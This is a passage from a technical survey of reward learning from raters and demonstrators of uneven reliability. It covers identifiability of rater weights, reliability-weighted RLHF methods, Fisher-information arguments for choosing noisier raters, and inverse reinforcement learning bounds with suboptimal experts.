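| Rater | A over B, gap of 1 | B over C, gap of 2 | A over C, gap of 3 |
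|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| β = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table has rank one, meaning that each cell is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Dividing one row by another gives the ratio of two βs, and dividing one column by another gives the ratio of two reward gaps. If a cell is missing because a rater never saw that pair, the rest of the table determines it. Only the common scale is undetermined, since doubling every β and halving every gap leaves the table unchanged.

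Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They exclude raters whose β is zero and require two kinds of connection among the rest. A chain of comparisons must link every item to every other item. A chain of raters must also link every rater to every other, where neighbours in the chain have both judged at least one same pair of items that differ in reward.

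The proof takes two solutions that predict the same choices. For any one rater, the reward gaps in the second solution must be a constant multiple of those in the first. Two raters who share a pair face the same gap, so they must have the same constant. The chain of raters links everyone through shared pairs, so all raters have the same constant. The chain of items then determines all rewards up to that constant and the choice of zero point.

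Two raters can be compared if they have judged the same pair, but a shared pair isn't necessary. Suppose one rater compares A with B and B with C, and another compares only A with C. The first rater's log odds for A over B and B over C add up to what that rater's log odds would be for A over C, which can be compared with the second rater's.

The rank-one prediction can also be tested. If a cardiologist is reliable about hearts but not rashes, or if two raters want different things, their rows will generally not be proportional. Proportional rows don't prove that the raters differ in skill, since the rows would also be proportional if some raters simply cared more than others.

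### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

If every β and every reward gap in the table changes sign, the products stay the same. Even unlimited data therefore can't rule out a solution in which the best items are ranked worst and every reliable rater is treated as contrary. Requiring every β to be positive removes this solution, but then the model can't represent a rater who really is contrary. If a model allows negative βs, something other than the raters' choices must determine the sign, and the usual assumption is that raters are on the whole better than chance. Dawid and Skene's algorithm relies on the same assumption when it starts from vote shares.

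Hosseini and colleagues tested a method that learns a reward function together with a signed β for each rater, so that it can accept, ignore or reverse a rater's judgments. The raters were simulated, with a β of 1 (reliable), 0 (random) or −1 (contrary). The researchers compared starting the reward function at zero everywhere with starting it at large random values.

| Four simulated raters | Correct sign, starting from zero | Correct sign, starting from large random rewards |
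|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% of runs | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 contrary | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero means the first update counts every rater's vote equally, so the larger group sets the direction and later updates reinforce it. The method therefore succeeds or fails completely depending on whether the reliable raters are the larger group. If most raters were Bangalore-style raters who prefer antibiotics for a cold, the method would give a physician who follows the guidelines a negative β, and would then count her vote against antibiotics as further evidence for them.

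Where reliable raters did outnumber contrary ones, reversing the contrary raters' judgments helped. In a simulated robot-arm task with one contrary rater in four, the robot eventually succeeded about 85% of the time, while its success rate stayed near zero under a standard method that weighted raters equally. Contrary raters were often more useful than random ones, as the log-odds formula predicts. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced a random rater with a contrary one in a walking task, early performance improved in three of four matched crowds. Each simulated rater in these robot tasks judged a separate set of pairs, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the shared reward network had to link their judgments.

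Some real raters look contrary. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The workers' agreement with the trusted label ranged from 9% to 100%. On a yes-or-no question, 9% is far worse than guessing, though the worker may have misread the instructions or judged very few comments.

### What happens with real raters

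Shejole and colleagues exploit the rank-one structure by arranging the products of β and reward in a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Each comparison is then a noisy measurement of the difference between two entries in one row. Recovering a low-rank matrix from such measurements is called matrix sensing. Their algorithm introduces an extra random variable for each comparison, which turns the logistic formula into a quadratic one. The algorithm can then alternate between solving exactly for the βs with the rewards held fixed and for the rewards with the βs held fixed.

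They prove that the fit never gets worse and that each round comes close to the best solution of its own sub-problem. The second guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to raters times items. Their larger real dataset has 4,091 raters and 9,150 items, or 37 million rater-item pairs, but only about 250,000 comparisons. The guarantee is probably of little use for data this sparse, so the case for the algorithm must rest on its empirical results.

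In that dataset, people judged which of two faces was older, and the true ages are on record. In the smaller dataset, they judged which of two passages was harder to read, and the correct answers come from standard reading levels.

| | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy with equal weights (Bradley-Terry) | 79.01% | 68.04% |
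| Accuracy with Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Accuracy with the matrix-sensing algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Gains of 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points are small. For the faces, the gain was probably small because the makers of the dataset had already removed raters who failed obvious comparisons, leaving few bad ones to find. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the pool, accuracy dropped substantially with equal weights but much less with methods that estimate reliability. For a developer who already screens raters, estimating reliability may hardly be worth the effort.

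REALM shows larger gains on real labels. It estimates reliability while training a language model to answer questions with K fixed options, using the formula

P(label y) = b × P_model(y) + (1 − b) / K

Here b is the rater's expertise. With probability b the label follows the model's prediction, and otherwise it is a random guess. Because the model generalises from one question to another, its predictions can replace the other raters' votes used in Dawid and Skene's algorithm, so one label per question is enough.

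Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three sets of crowd labels from raters of very uneven reliability, using two model sizes and either one label or all labels per item. REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 combinations, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. On the Wikipedia attack comments with one label each, the smaller model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM, against 84.7% when trained as if every label were correct. But the researchers included only the raters who agreed most and least with the trusted labels, so the gains would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM did about as well as the alternatives.

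They also simulated raters on five question-answering tests, where REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 settings. REALM ranked the raters in the right order, but its estimated values were unreliable when questions had only two options. A rater who is right 90% of the time on such questions should get a reliability b of 0.8, but REALM estimated between 0.28 and 0.44, which corresponds to 64% to 72% accuracy. With only two options, random guessing by the rater looks much like uncertainty in the model's predictions.

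A more surprising result comes from a setting of the two-option test in which one rater was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. Those two were far less accurate than guessing, and only 37% of all labels were correct. The largest model scored 26% when it took the labels at face value and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. A method that trusts the majority would have treated the two inaccurate raters as reliable and the accurate one as unreliable. REALM presumably avoided this error because the language model already had some knowledge of the subject before it was trained on the labels.

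Huang and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to preferences between chatbot answers. Their main dataset, MultiPref, contains 227 people's verdicts on the same 10,461 pairs that Jha used to compare crowd raters with experts. The raters' average estimated reliability was 0.646, where random choice among the three verdicts would score about 0.33. The researchers trained language models on the estimated verdicts, giving more influence to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With one common training method, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a GPT-4 model on difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate without the reliability estimates was 42.5%.

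It is less clear that the gain came from giving better raters more weight. The algorithm classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, and training excludes ties, so some of the benefit may come from discarding ambiguous pairs. Simply dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the win rate to 45.2%, achieving about half of the full gain. Huang and colleagues also saw improvements on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. They treated the first label on each pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on, although labels in the same position may come from many people.

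### Raters with short records

Some MultiPref raters had reliability scores below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of them had judged very few pairs. Such small samples are a serious problem for any method that reverses the votes of low-scoring raters. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 22% chance of getting at most one of three questions right. If a score of one out of three is used directly as the estimate of reliability, the rater gets a weight of −0.69 and their votes are reversed.

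The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average of the group:

estimate = ω × own record + (1 − ω) × group average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

In this formula, τ² is the true variance between raters (τ here is unrelated to the drift penalty in RLHF), and V is the variance of the noise in one rater's record. Suppose raters average 70% accuracy and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. A rater's own record then counts for 13% of the estimate after three questions and 83% after 100. The unlucky rater with one right answer out of three gets an estimated accuracy of 65% and a positive weight.

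*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to the way people use a rating scale. Raters differ in how generous or strict they are and in how widely they spread their scores. PEBS gives each rater an offset and a slope that convert the reward model's output into that person's scores. Raj tested it on 1,394 real participants in PRISM, an international collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The typical error in predicting a held-out score fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the benefit came from accounting for how generous or strict each rater was.

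This corrects the size of scores, but a positive slope never changes which of two answers ranks higher, so the accuracy of predicted preferences stayed at 68.3%. PEBS needed about five ratings per person before it beat applying the same correction to everyone, and predictions got worse for 28% of participants. The method also doesn't show which raters are right. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to lasting differences in what raters value, and a developer may not want to treat those differences as error.

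### Learning weights from trusted examples

A small set of trusted comparisons can replace the assumption that most raters are right. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give every training comparison its own weight, starting at 1. They train a reward model, measure its error on the trusted set, and calculate how slightly increasing each comparison's weight would have changed that error. Then they raise the weights for which an increase would reduce the error, lower the others, and repeat.

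Their training data included 155,577 real comparisons from visitors to Chatbot Arena. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and code, made by qualified raters or automatic checks. On separate test comparisons of the same kind, the reward model's average loss fell from 0.663 with equal weights to 0.557 with learned weights. Always predicting a 50% chance would give a loss of 0.693, so with equal weights the model had learned very little about technical answers from ordinary visitors' votes.

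The method can also weigh whole sources against one another. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 that a Gemini model had labelled. With equal weights, the mixture was no better than the human data alone, but with learned weights it was better than either source alone. When they added comparisons that Chatbot Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights on those comparisons tended to fall.

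These weights measure usefulness for a purpose, which isn't the same as reliability. A careful comparison of two poems may get a low weight because it provides little information about mathematics. *Reliability-aware preference learning for LLM reward models* (2025), by Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, addresses reliability more directly. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how reliable each judgment is and weights the training of the reward model accordingly.

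Trusted comparisons are expensive, and a developer could train on them instead of using them to set rater weights. Driss and colleagues compared the options at several budgets and got the best results by keeping 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

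## The case for learning from raters' mistakes

If raters make more mistakes on close calls, their error rate on a comparison shows how close it was. A learner that knows a rater's β can use the errors to estimate how much better one answer is than another, which it needs to know whenever it has to trade a small gain against a large one. Weighting by reliability treats mistakes only as harmful, but a less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask because their mistakes provide this information.

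### How an error rate measures a reward gap

A rater with a β of 50 picks the better item more than 99.9% of the time whether the reward gap is 0.2 or 2, so this rater's answers show which item is better but not by how much. A rater with a β of 1 picks the better item 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 88% of the time at a gap of 2, and a hundred answers are enough to tell those two rates apart.

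Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much one answer tells them about an unknown quantity. Let Δ be the reward gap and p the chance that the rater picks the better item. As Δ grows, p rises at a rate of βp(1 − p), while a single answer varies at random with a variance of p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

information = (βp(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = β²p(1 − p)

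A high β helps because the rater's choices respond more to a change in the gap, but it also hurts because p(1 − p) approaches zero as the rater's mistakes become rare. The figures below come from the formula, not from an experiment.

| Rater's β | Information per answer, gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
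| 10 | 10.5 | 0.005 | under 0.000001 |

From 100 comparisons of a pair with a gap of 1, a learner can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.23 if the rater's β is 1 and 0.15 if it is 2. A rater with a β of 10 makes a mistake on such a pair about once in 22,000 comparisons, so 100 answers would almost certainly contain none, and the learner could conclude only that the gap isn't small.

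A comparison is most informative about the gap Δ when βΔ is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. The ideal β is therefore 12 for a gap of 0.2 but only 1.2 for a gap of 2. Many real raters make more mistakes than the ideal 8%. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference-based learning in which people erred 12% to 37% of the time. On a typical comparison, replacing such a rater with a more reliable one would probably improve the estimates of both the gap and the order.

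An expert can also measure a wide gap if there are items in between. Suppose two answers are 2 apart, the items between them divide the gap into ten steps of 0.2, and a rater with a β of 10 judges each step 100 times. Adding up the ten estimates gives the whole gap with a standard error of about 0.1. A rater with a β of 1 who compares the two end points 1,000 times gets the same precision. Both methods work because the rater sometimes errs on the pairs being compared, and a developer can arrange this by choosing a noisier rater or a harder pair.

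### Choosing the most informative rater

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a rule for choosing raters. The learner is given every rater's β and keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each pair of items and each rater, it calculates how likely each answer is, how Bayes' rule would update the distribution after that answer, and how far the updated distribution would be from the true reward function. Because the true reward function is unknown, the learner averages this error over its current distribution. It then sends the pair to the rater with the lowest expected error.

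They prove that, given unlimited random questions, the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward function, provided every β is positive and finite. In the proof, each answer on average shifts the odds towards the true function and away from any rival, unless both predict the same choice probabilities. At a β of 0, every function predicts a coin flip, so the odds never move. At an infinite β, two functions that agree on which item is better predict the same answer, even if they disagree about how much better it is.

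A perfect rater is less of a handicap than this suggests, because different questions can provide the information that errors would. Suppose a perfect rater will give up two points of a restaurant's cleanliness for one extra point of spiciness, but not three. This shows roughly how much the rater values one feature relative to the other. Choices between a sure outcome and a gamble can reveal the same kind of ratio, leaving only the arbitrary unit of reward unknown.

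Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward was a weighted sum of a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it catered to vegans. The 21 raters had βs evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and the learner asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. The learner estimated the weights more accurately with the rule than when it always asked the rater with the highest β, always asked a rater with a β of 1, or chose raters at random.

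The best β fell as the learner's beliefs became more certain. At first the learner didn't know which restaurant in a pair was better, and it could find out quickly from a reliable rater. Once it knew the order, it learned more from raters who sometimes got the order wrong.

However, the choice of scale favoured the noisier raters. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so the reward gaps had a standard deviation of about 30. At a gap of 30, even a rater with a β of 0.2 is right more than 99% of the time, so all the "noisy" raters in this simulation, except the one who answered at random, would count as experts on most real panels.

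### When expertise depends on the comparison

Daniels-Koch and Freedman got good results from the opposite policy, which always asks the rater with the highest β for each comparison. Their simulated raters each have a region of competence. With four raters, the policy raised the average final score from 396 to 756 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and from 259 to 890 in a walking task. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the pole scores varied so much between runs that the gain in that task is uncertain.

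These results are compatible with those of Barnett and colleagues. Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared the most expert rater with a randomly chosen one, who would often judge outside their area of competence. They didn't test a rule that picks the most informative rater. Their learner also seems to have used β only to select raters, not to interpret their answers, and a learner can't use errors to measure anything without an expected error rate.

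They also paired similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one region, to avoid comparisons that no rater understood. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because nearly identical clips teach the learner little. When they also favored pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, the scores were 939 for walking and 794 for the pole.

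### The hidden utility bandit

Barnett and colleagues' learner only has to learn, but a deployed system must also act, and raters cost money. Freedman and colleagues combine learning, acting, and paying raters in a problem they call a hidden utility bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. At each step, the system either pulls one of several arms or pays a rater to compare two items. An arm produces an item at random, with fixed but unknown probabilities, and the system earns the item's utility without observing that utility. The system tries to earn as much as possible over time, with later earnings counting for less.

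Their main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At the first conference, 80% of papers are on applications and 20% on theory, for an average value of 6.6. At the second, 20% are on applications and 80% on benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank the same in both cases, so a rater who never errs when comparing two kinds of paper can't tell the system which conference to recommend.

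Freedman and colleagues solve the problem by converting it into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe planning when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are the utilities and the arms' probabilities. At each step, the system pulls an arm or queries a rater, then updates its beliefs based on what it observes. An algorithm called Active Teacher Selection simulates many possible futures from the current beliefs and takes the action that leads to the best ones, whereas Barnett and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead. With more simulations per step, the algorithm's choices approach the best possible.

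Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the conference task 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. They compared their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, with simpler ones that explore at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stick with the conference that looks best. All the algorithms found the best conference about equally well, but Active Teacher Selection earned the most and estimated the utilities most accurately. When it couldn't choose which rater to ask, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

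This is good evidence for choosing raters, but weak evidence for learning from their mistakes. The three raters had βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. The third almost never errs. The second is right only 50.7% of the time at a gap of 3, and would have to answer about 10,000 questions before the difference in accuracy between a gap of 3 and a gap of 1 equalled one standard error. So neither rater's answers could be used to measure the gaps within a run. The simpler algorithms also relied on the second rater's answers, which badly handicapped them.

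The planner needs each rater's β. Freedman and colleagues estimate these from the raters' choices on a shared pair, setting the largest estimate to 1. They tested this on two simulated raters with βs of 0.01 and 1 and got a mean squared error of 0.061, which they call accurate. But that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.25, which is 25 times the smaller β. A learner that mistook a β of 0.01 for 0.25 would underestimate every gap by a factor of 25.

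Their second example, a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, suits the argument better. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, the items are symptoms, and the "raters" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory (PCR) test, with βs of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. Having no symptoms is worth 8, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5. By the information formula, the survey is the most informative of the three for the gaps between no symptoms and a cough (5) or a fever (7.5), and it is by far the cheapest.

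Active Teacher Selection needed far fewer costly tests than the simpler algorithms to find the better vaccine. An algorithm that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial, but it never learned which vaccine worked best.

### Choosing the question and the rater together

In all of these experiments except Daniels-Koch and Freedman's, chance decides which items a rater compares. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select the question and the rater together. They give each rater a separate β for each topic and score every combination of question and rater by

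β²p(1 − p) × (how uncertain the learner is about the difference between the two answers)

The first factor is the information formula above. The second steers the learner towards kinds of difference where its estimate is still uncertain. The learner chooses the combination of question and rater with the highest score, which shrinks the region of plausible reward functions as much as possible. After each answer, it updates its estimate and scores the combinations again. Liu and colleagues prove that the rater with the highest β isn't always the most informative, and that with enough data, choosing both the question and the rater does at least as well as choosing only one of them.

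They tested the method on simulated raters and on PRISM, the collection of real people's ratings that Raj used. On PRISM, the reward model picked one of two to four answers to each question, and the last column shows the average score people had given the answers it picked.

| What the learner chooses | Error in simulated reward weights | Human score of chosen PRISM answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
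| Question and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Question only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 |

The gains were large in simulation but small with real people. When the learner selected comparisons in batches of 100 instead of 50, its advantage over random selection on PRISM fell from 1.0 to 0.5 points. To estimate the βs, Liu and colleagues sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then set every group's β on one topic to 1. This assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic, which may be false.

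One proposal is to send legal questions to people from other fields as well as to lawyers. The theorem supports this only if non-lawyers make the same kinds of mistakes as lawyers, but more often. A layperson who consistently misunderstands a legal rule would mislead the learner.

### When β is wrong or raters want different things

A learner can infer only the product βΔ from a rater's choices, so if it assumes that β is 2 when it is actually 1, it will estimate every gap Δ at half its true size. Such mistakes are more dangerous when the learner selects raters, because different people then judge different pairs. The learner may misjudge some gaps more than others and rank the wrong answer first, as can also happen with pooling.

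Liu and colleagues added random errors of up to 3 to βs that ranged from 0 to 2, and their method still worked. However, they describe using the wrong βs only to choose questions and raters, not to interpret the answers. They also tested only overestimates of β.

Engineers face the same limit when a sensor records only whether a signal is positive or negative. Without noise, doubling the signal doesn't change any reading. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) explains that adding noise makes it possible to recover the signal's size, but that the standard method requires knowing how the noise is distributed. *Human irrationality* (2021) similarly proves that a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than a perfectly rational person's, if the learner has the correct model of that person.

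The raters must also share an objective. If 70% of answers favour A, the raters may all slightly prefer A, or 70% may strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that when people have different utilities between 0 and 1 and each makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than a certain share of the best achievable average utility. By the paper's formula, that limit is about 92% at a β of 1 but only 20% at a β of 10. More reliable choices (higher β) make the worst case worse because they carry less information about how strongly people feel.

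### Errors from inattention

Crowd-BT allows for mistakes that don't depend on the gap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper, did too, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper didn't explain the 10% figure, and estimates the rate from data instead. The simulated raters in *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference-based learning, can also flip answers at a fixed rate.

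If inattention caused every mistake, the error rate would be the same at every gap and would reveal nothing about the gap's size. If a rater instead answers at random 10% of the time, the chance of picking the better item is 0.9p + 0.05, where p is the chance when the rater is paying attention. At a gap of 1, this reduces the information in each answer by about a quarter for a rater with a β of 1, from 0.20 to 0.15, but by about three quarters for a rater with a β of 4, from 0.28 to 0.07. The more reliable rater loses more because they rarely make mistakes when paying attention, so most of their errors come from random answers.

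A learner that doesn't allow for inattention also gets the gaps wrong. Given a rater's correct β of 4, a learner that ignores the 10% of random answers infers a gap of 0.66 when the true gap is 1, and 0.74 when the true gap is 3 or 10, so all large gaps look the same size. Anchor items with obvious answers can help, because a rater's error rate on them shows how often the rater isn't paying attention. Even then, the learner can use errors to measure only gaps small enough to cause more mistakes than inattention does.

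### Differences that are hard to see

The method assumes that raters find a comparison hard because the two answers are close in value. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) challenges this assumption with an example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because the choice rates are the same, the standard formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

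The reverse error may be worse. When researchers planted subtle factual errors in long answers, raters preferred the more accurate answer 77% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 would infer a gap of 1.2 from that rate, whether the error was an unimportant date or a fatal dose. If the raters missed the error because it was hard to spot, the rate depends on how visible the error was, and the learner can't use it to infer how much the error mattered.

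Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no error rate for that pair. A reward model can still combine evidence from similar pairs, but then the estimated gap depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict, and the raters didn't actually pay anything. Still, the results suggest that people can report the size of a difference fairly consistently, so a developer may not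 need to infer it from raters' mistakes.

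## The case for using demonstrators of unequal skill to narrow down the objective

A demonstrator who always makes the same choice gives a learner no mistakes from which to estimate how much that choice matters. But if a slightly weaker demonstrator chooses differently, and the learner knows roughly how much worse that demonstrator is overall, the choice can't matter by more than that amount. Some researchers use this reasoning to rule out reward functions. They don't need a model of how people err, but someone has to state how good each demonstrator is.

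### What one optimal demonstrator leaves open

Suppose a physician always recommends rest and fluids for a cold, and the learner knows that her choices are optimal. The learner can conclude that adding antibiotics is no better, but it can't tell whether they would be a trivial waste or a serious harm, because she would make the same choice either way.

The reward functions that fit the demonstrations make up the feasible reward set. For one optimal demonstrator, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write every member of the set in the form

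r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards. The last term, ζ(s, a), is the loss from taking action a instead of the best one. It is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative amount, within the limits of the reward scale, for actions she doesn't take.

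The demonstrations don't determine V either. A reward function can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving without changing the best choices in that environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity remains even if the demonstrator chooses partly at random and the learner knows the model behind those choices. For a system that has to make trade-offs, the ambiguity in ζ is worse than the ambiguity in V, because ζ measures how bad each mistake is.

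### A second demonstrator who is nearly as good

Poiani and colleagues add weaker demonstrators to the optimal one. Their example is a racing team that can watch its test drivers and young talents as well as its professionals. For each weaker demonstrator, the learner receives an upper bound ξ on how far that person's total reward can fall short of the optimal demonstrator's from any starting state.

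In their simplest case there are two states. In one of them, the optimal demonstrator takes action A₁ and the weaker one takes A₂. In the other, both do the same thing. The two demonstrators' totals can therefore differ only by the reward gap between A₁ and A₂, which gives

0 ≤ r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ

The left-hand inequality comes from the optimal demonstrator and the right-hand one from the weaker demonstrator. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the right-hand inequality rules out 81% of the reward pairs that the left-hand one allows. Similarly, if a junior doctor always adds antibiotics for a cold, and her advice is at most 0.1 worse than the physician's, then adding antibiotics lowers the reward by at most 0.1.

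A weaker demonstrator helps most if they act differently from the optimal one but perform nearly as well. Someone who copies the optimal demonstrator adds nothing, and neither does someone who might be arbitrarily bad, because their choices are compatible with any loss.

For longer tasks, Poiani and colleagues derive a limit on the loss from each action that the weaker demonstrator takes and the optimal one avoids:

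ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / (d(s) · π(a | s))

In this formula, d(s) is the expected number of times the weaker demonstrator visits the state, with later visits discounted, and π(a | s) is the probability that they take the action there. Suppose they visit the state once and ξ is 0.1. If they always take the action, it can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one. If they take it one time in ten, the limit rises to 1, and if they take it one time in a hundred, to 10. The most useful demonstrator here is therefore one who makes the same inferior choice every time, whereas a learner that measures gaps by error rates needs demonstrators whose choices vary.

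Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set always takes at least as much data as estimating the set for a single optimal demonstrator. It can take much more if the weaker demonstrators act partly at random, because the learner must then estimate the probabilities of their rare actions. They also show that the simple method of sampling every state and action equally often needs close to the minimum amount of data when the weaker demonstrators are nearly optimal.

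### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Poiani and colleagues assume that one demonstrator is optimal, and few developers could be sure of that. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption and requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal.

They describe behaviour by its occupancy d(s, a), the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a person spends in state s taking action a. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding up gives the person's return, r · d. The shortfall of demonstrator k under a reward function r is

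SubOpt(r, dₖ) = max over d of (r · d) − r · dₖ

where the maximum covers every possible way of behaving. If ξₖ is the limit for demonstrator k, the feasible set is

R(D) = {r : SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ ξₖ for every demonstrator k}

Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions, and the learner keeps those that none of them rules out. The conditions can all be written as linear inequalities, so a standard linear program can search the remaining set. To fix the unit of reward, Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

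For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have chest pain and half have a rash, and each complaint has a right treatment that is better than the wrong one by 0.2. A cardiologist always treats chest pain correctly and rashes wrongly, and a dermatologist does the reverse. Each falls short of optimal by 0.1 per patient on average. The learner knows this figure but not which treatments are right.

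A reward function might be correct about rashes but score the wrong treatment for chest pain 0.2 higher than the right one. Under this function, the cardiologist would be wrong about every patient and fall short by 0.2. That exceeds the limit, so the learner discards the function. The limits also rule out any function in which the right treatment for either complaint is better by more than 0.2.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. The set shrinks exactly when some reward function still in it would give the new demonstrator a shortfall above their limit. Kim and colleagues give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. If earlier demonstrators have covered n combinations of state and action, and the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on others, the set shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n. With 50 combinations covered and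 a new demonstrator who spends 20% of their time on others, the limit must be below 0.004 to meet this test, which is very strict.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure success by whether truly optimal behaviour, d*, is also optimal under the reward functions left in the set. Their measure, the gap, is the largest shortfall of d* under any of those functions. Both theorems assume that the limits haven't ruled out the true objective.

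The first theorem covers demonstrators who come close to optimal behaviour, individually or on average:

Gap ≤ min over (d, ξ) of (‖d − d*‖₁ + ξ)

The minimum is taken over every demonstrator and every weighted average of demonstrators, with their limits averaged using the same weights. ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. If one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Adding any number of bad demonstrators doesn't weaken this guarantee.

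The second theorem doesn't require near-optimal behaviour. Let r̃ be any reward function under which d* falls short by more than δ. To rule it out, there must be a demonstrator k and another reward function r′, under which d* is optimal, such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) > 0 and ξₖ − δ ≤ SubOpt(r′, dₖ) ≤ ξₖ

The first condition says that replacing r′ with r̃ helps optimal behaviour more than it helps demonstrator k. The second says that, under r′, the demonstrator is already within δ of the limit. If every such r̃ has a matching demonstrator, the gap is at most δ. The proof splits the demonstrator's shortfall into three parts:

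SubOpt(r̃, dₖ) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) + SubOpt(r′, dₖ)

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ξₖ − δ. Their sum is more than ξₖ, so r̃ breaks the demonstrator's limit.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but it requires much more than a demonstration of every right action. A reward function could reward only one action that optimal behaviour never includes. Optimal behaviour would then earn nothing and couldn't outperform any demonstrator, so the first condition would fail. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a δ smaller than the largest reward such a function could give. In the clinic, a function that rewards only the wrong chest-pain treatment could give 0.5 per patient, while the true loss from treating everyone wrongly is only 0.2. The limits may still exclude such functions, but this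 theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Flat and reversed rewards

A flat reward function gives every action the same value. Any behaviour is optimal under it, so no set of limits can exclude it. A system that learned such a function would have no basis for choosing one treatment over another.

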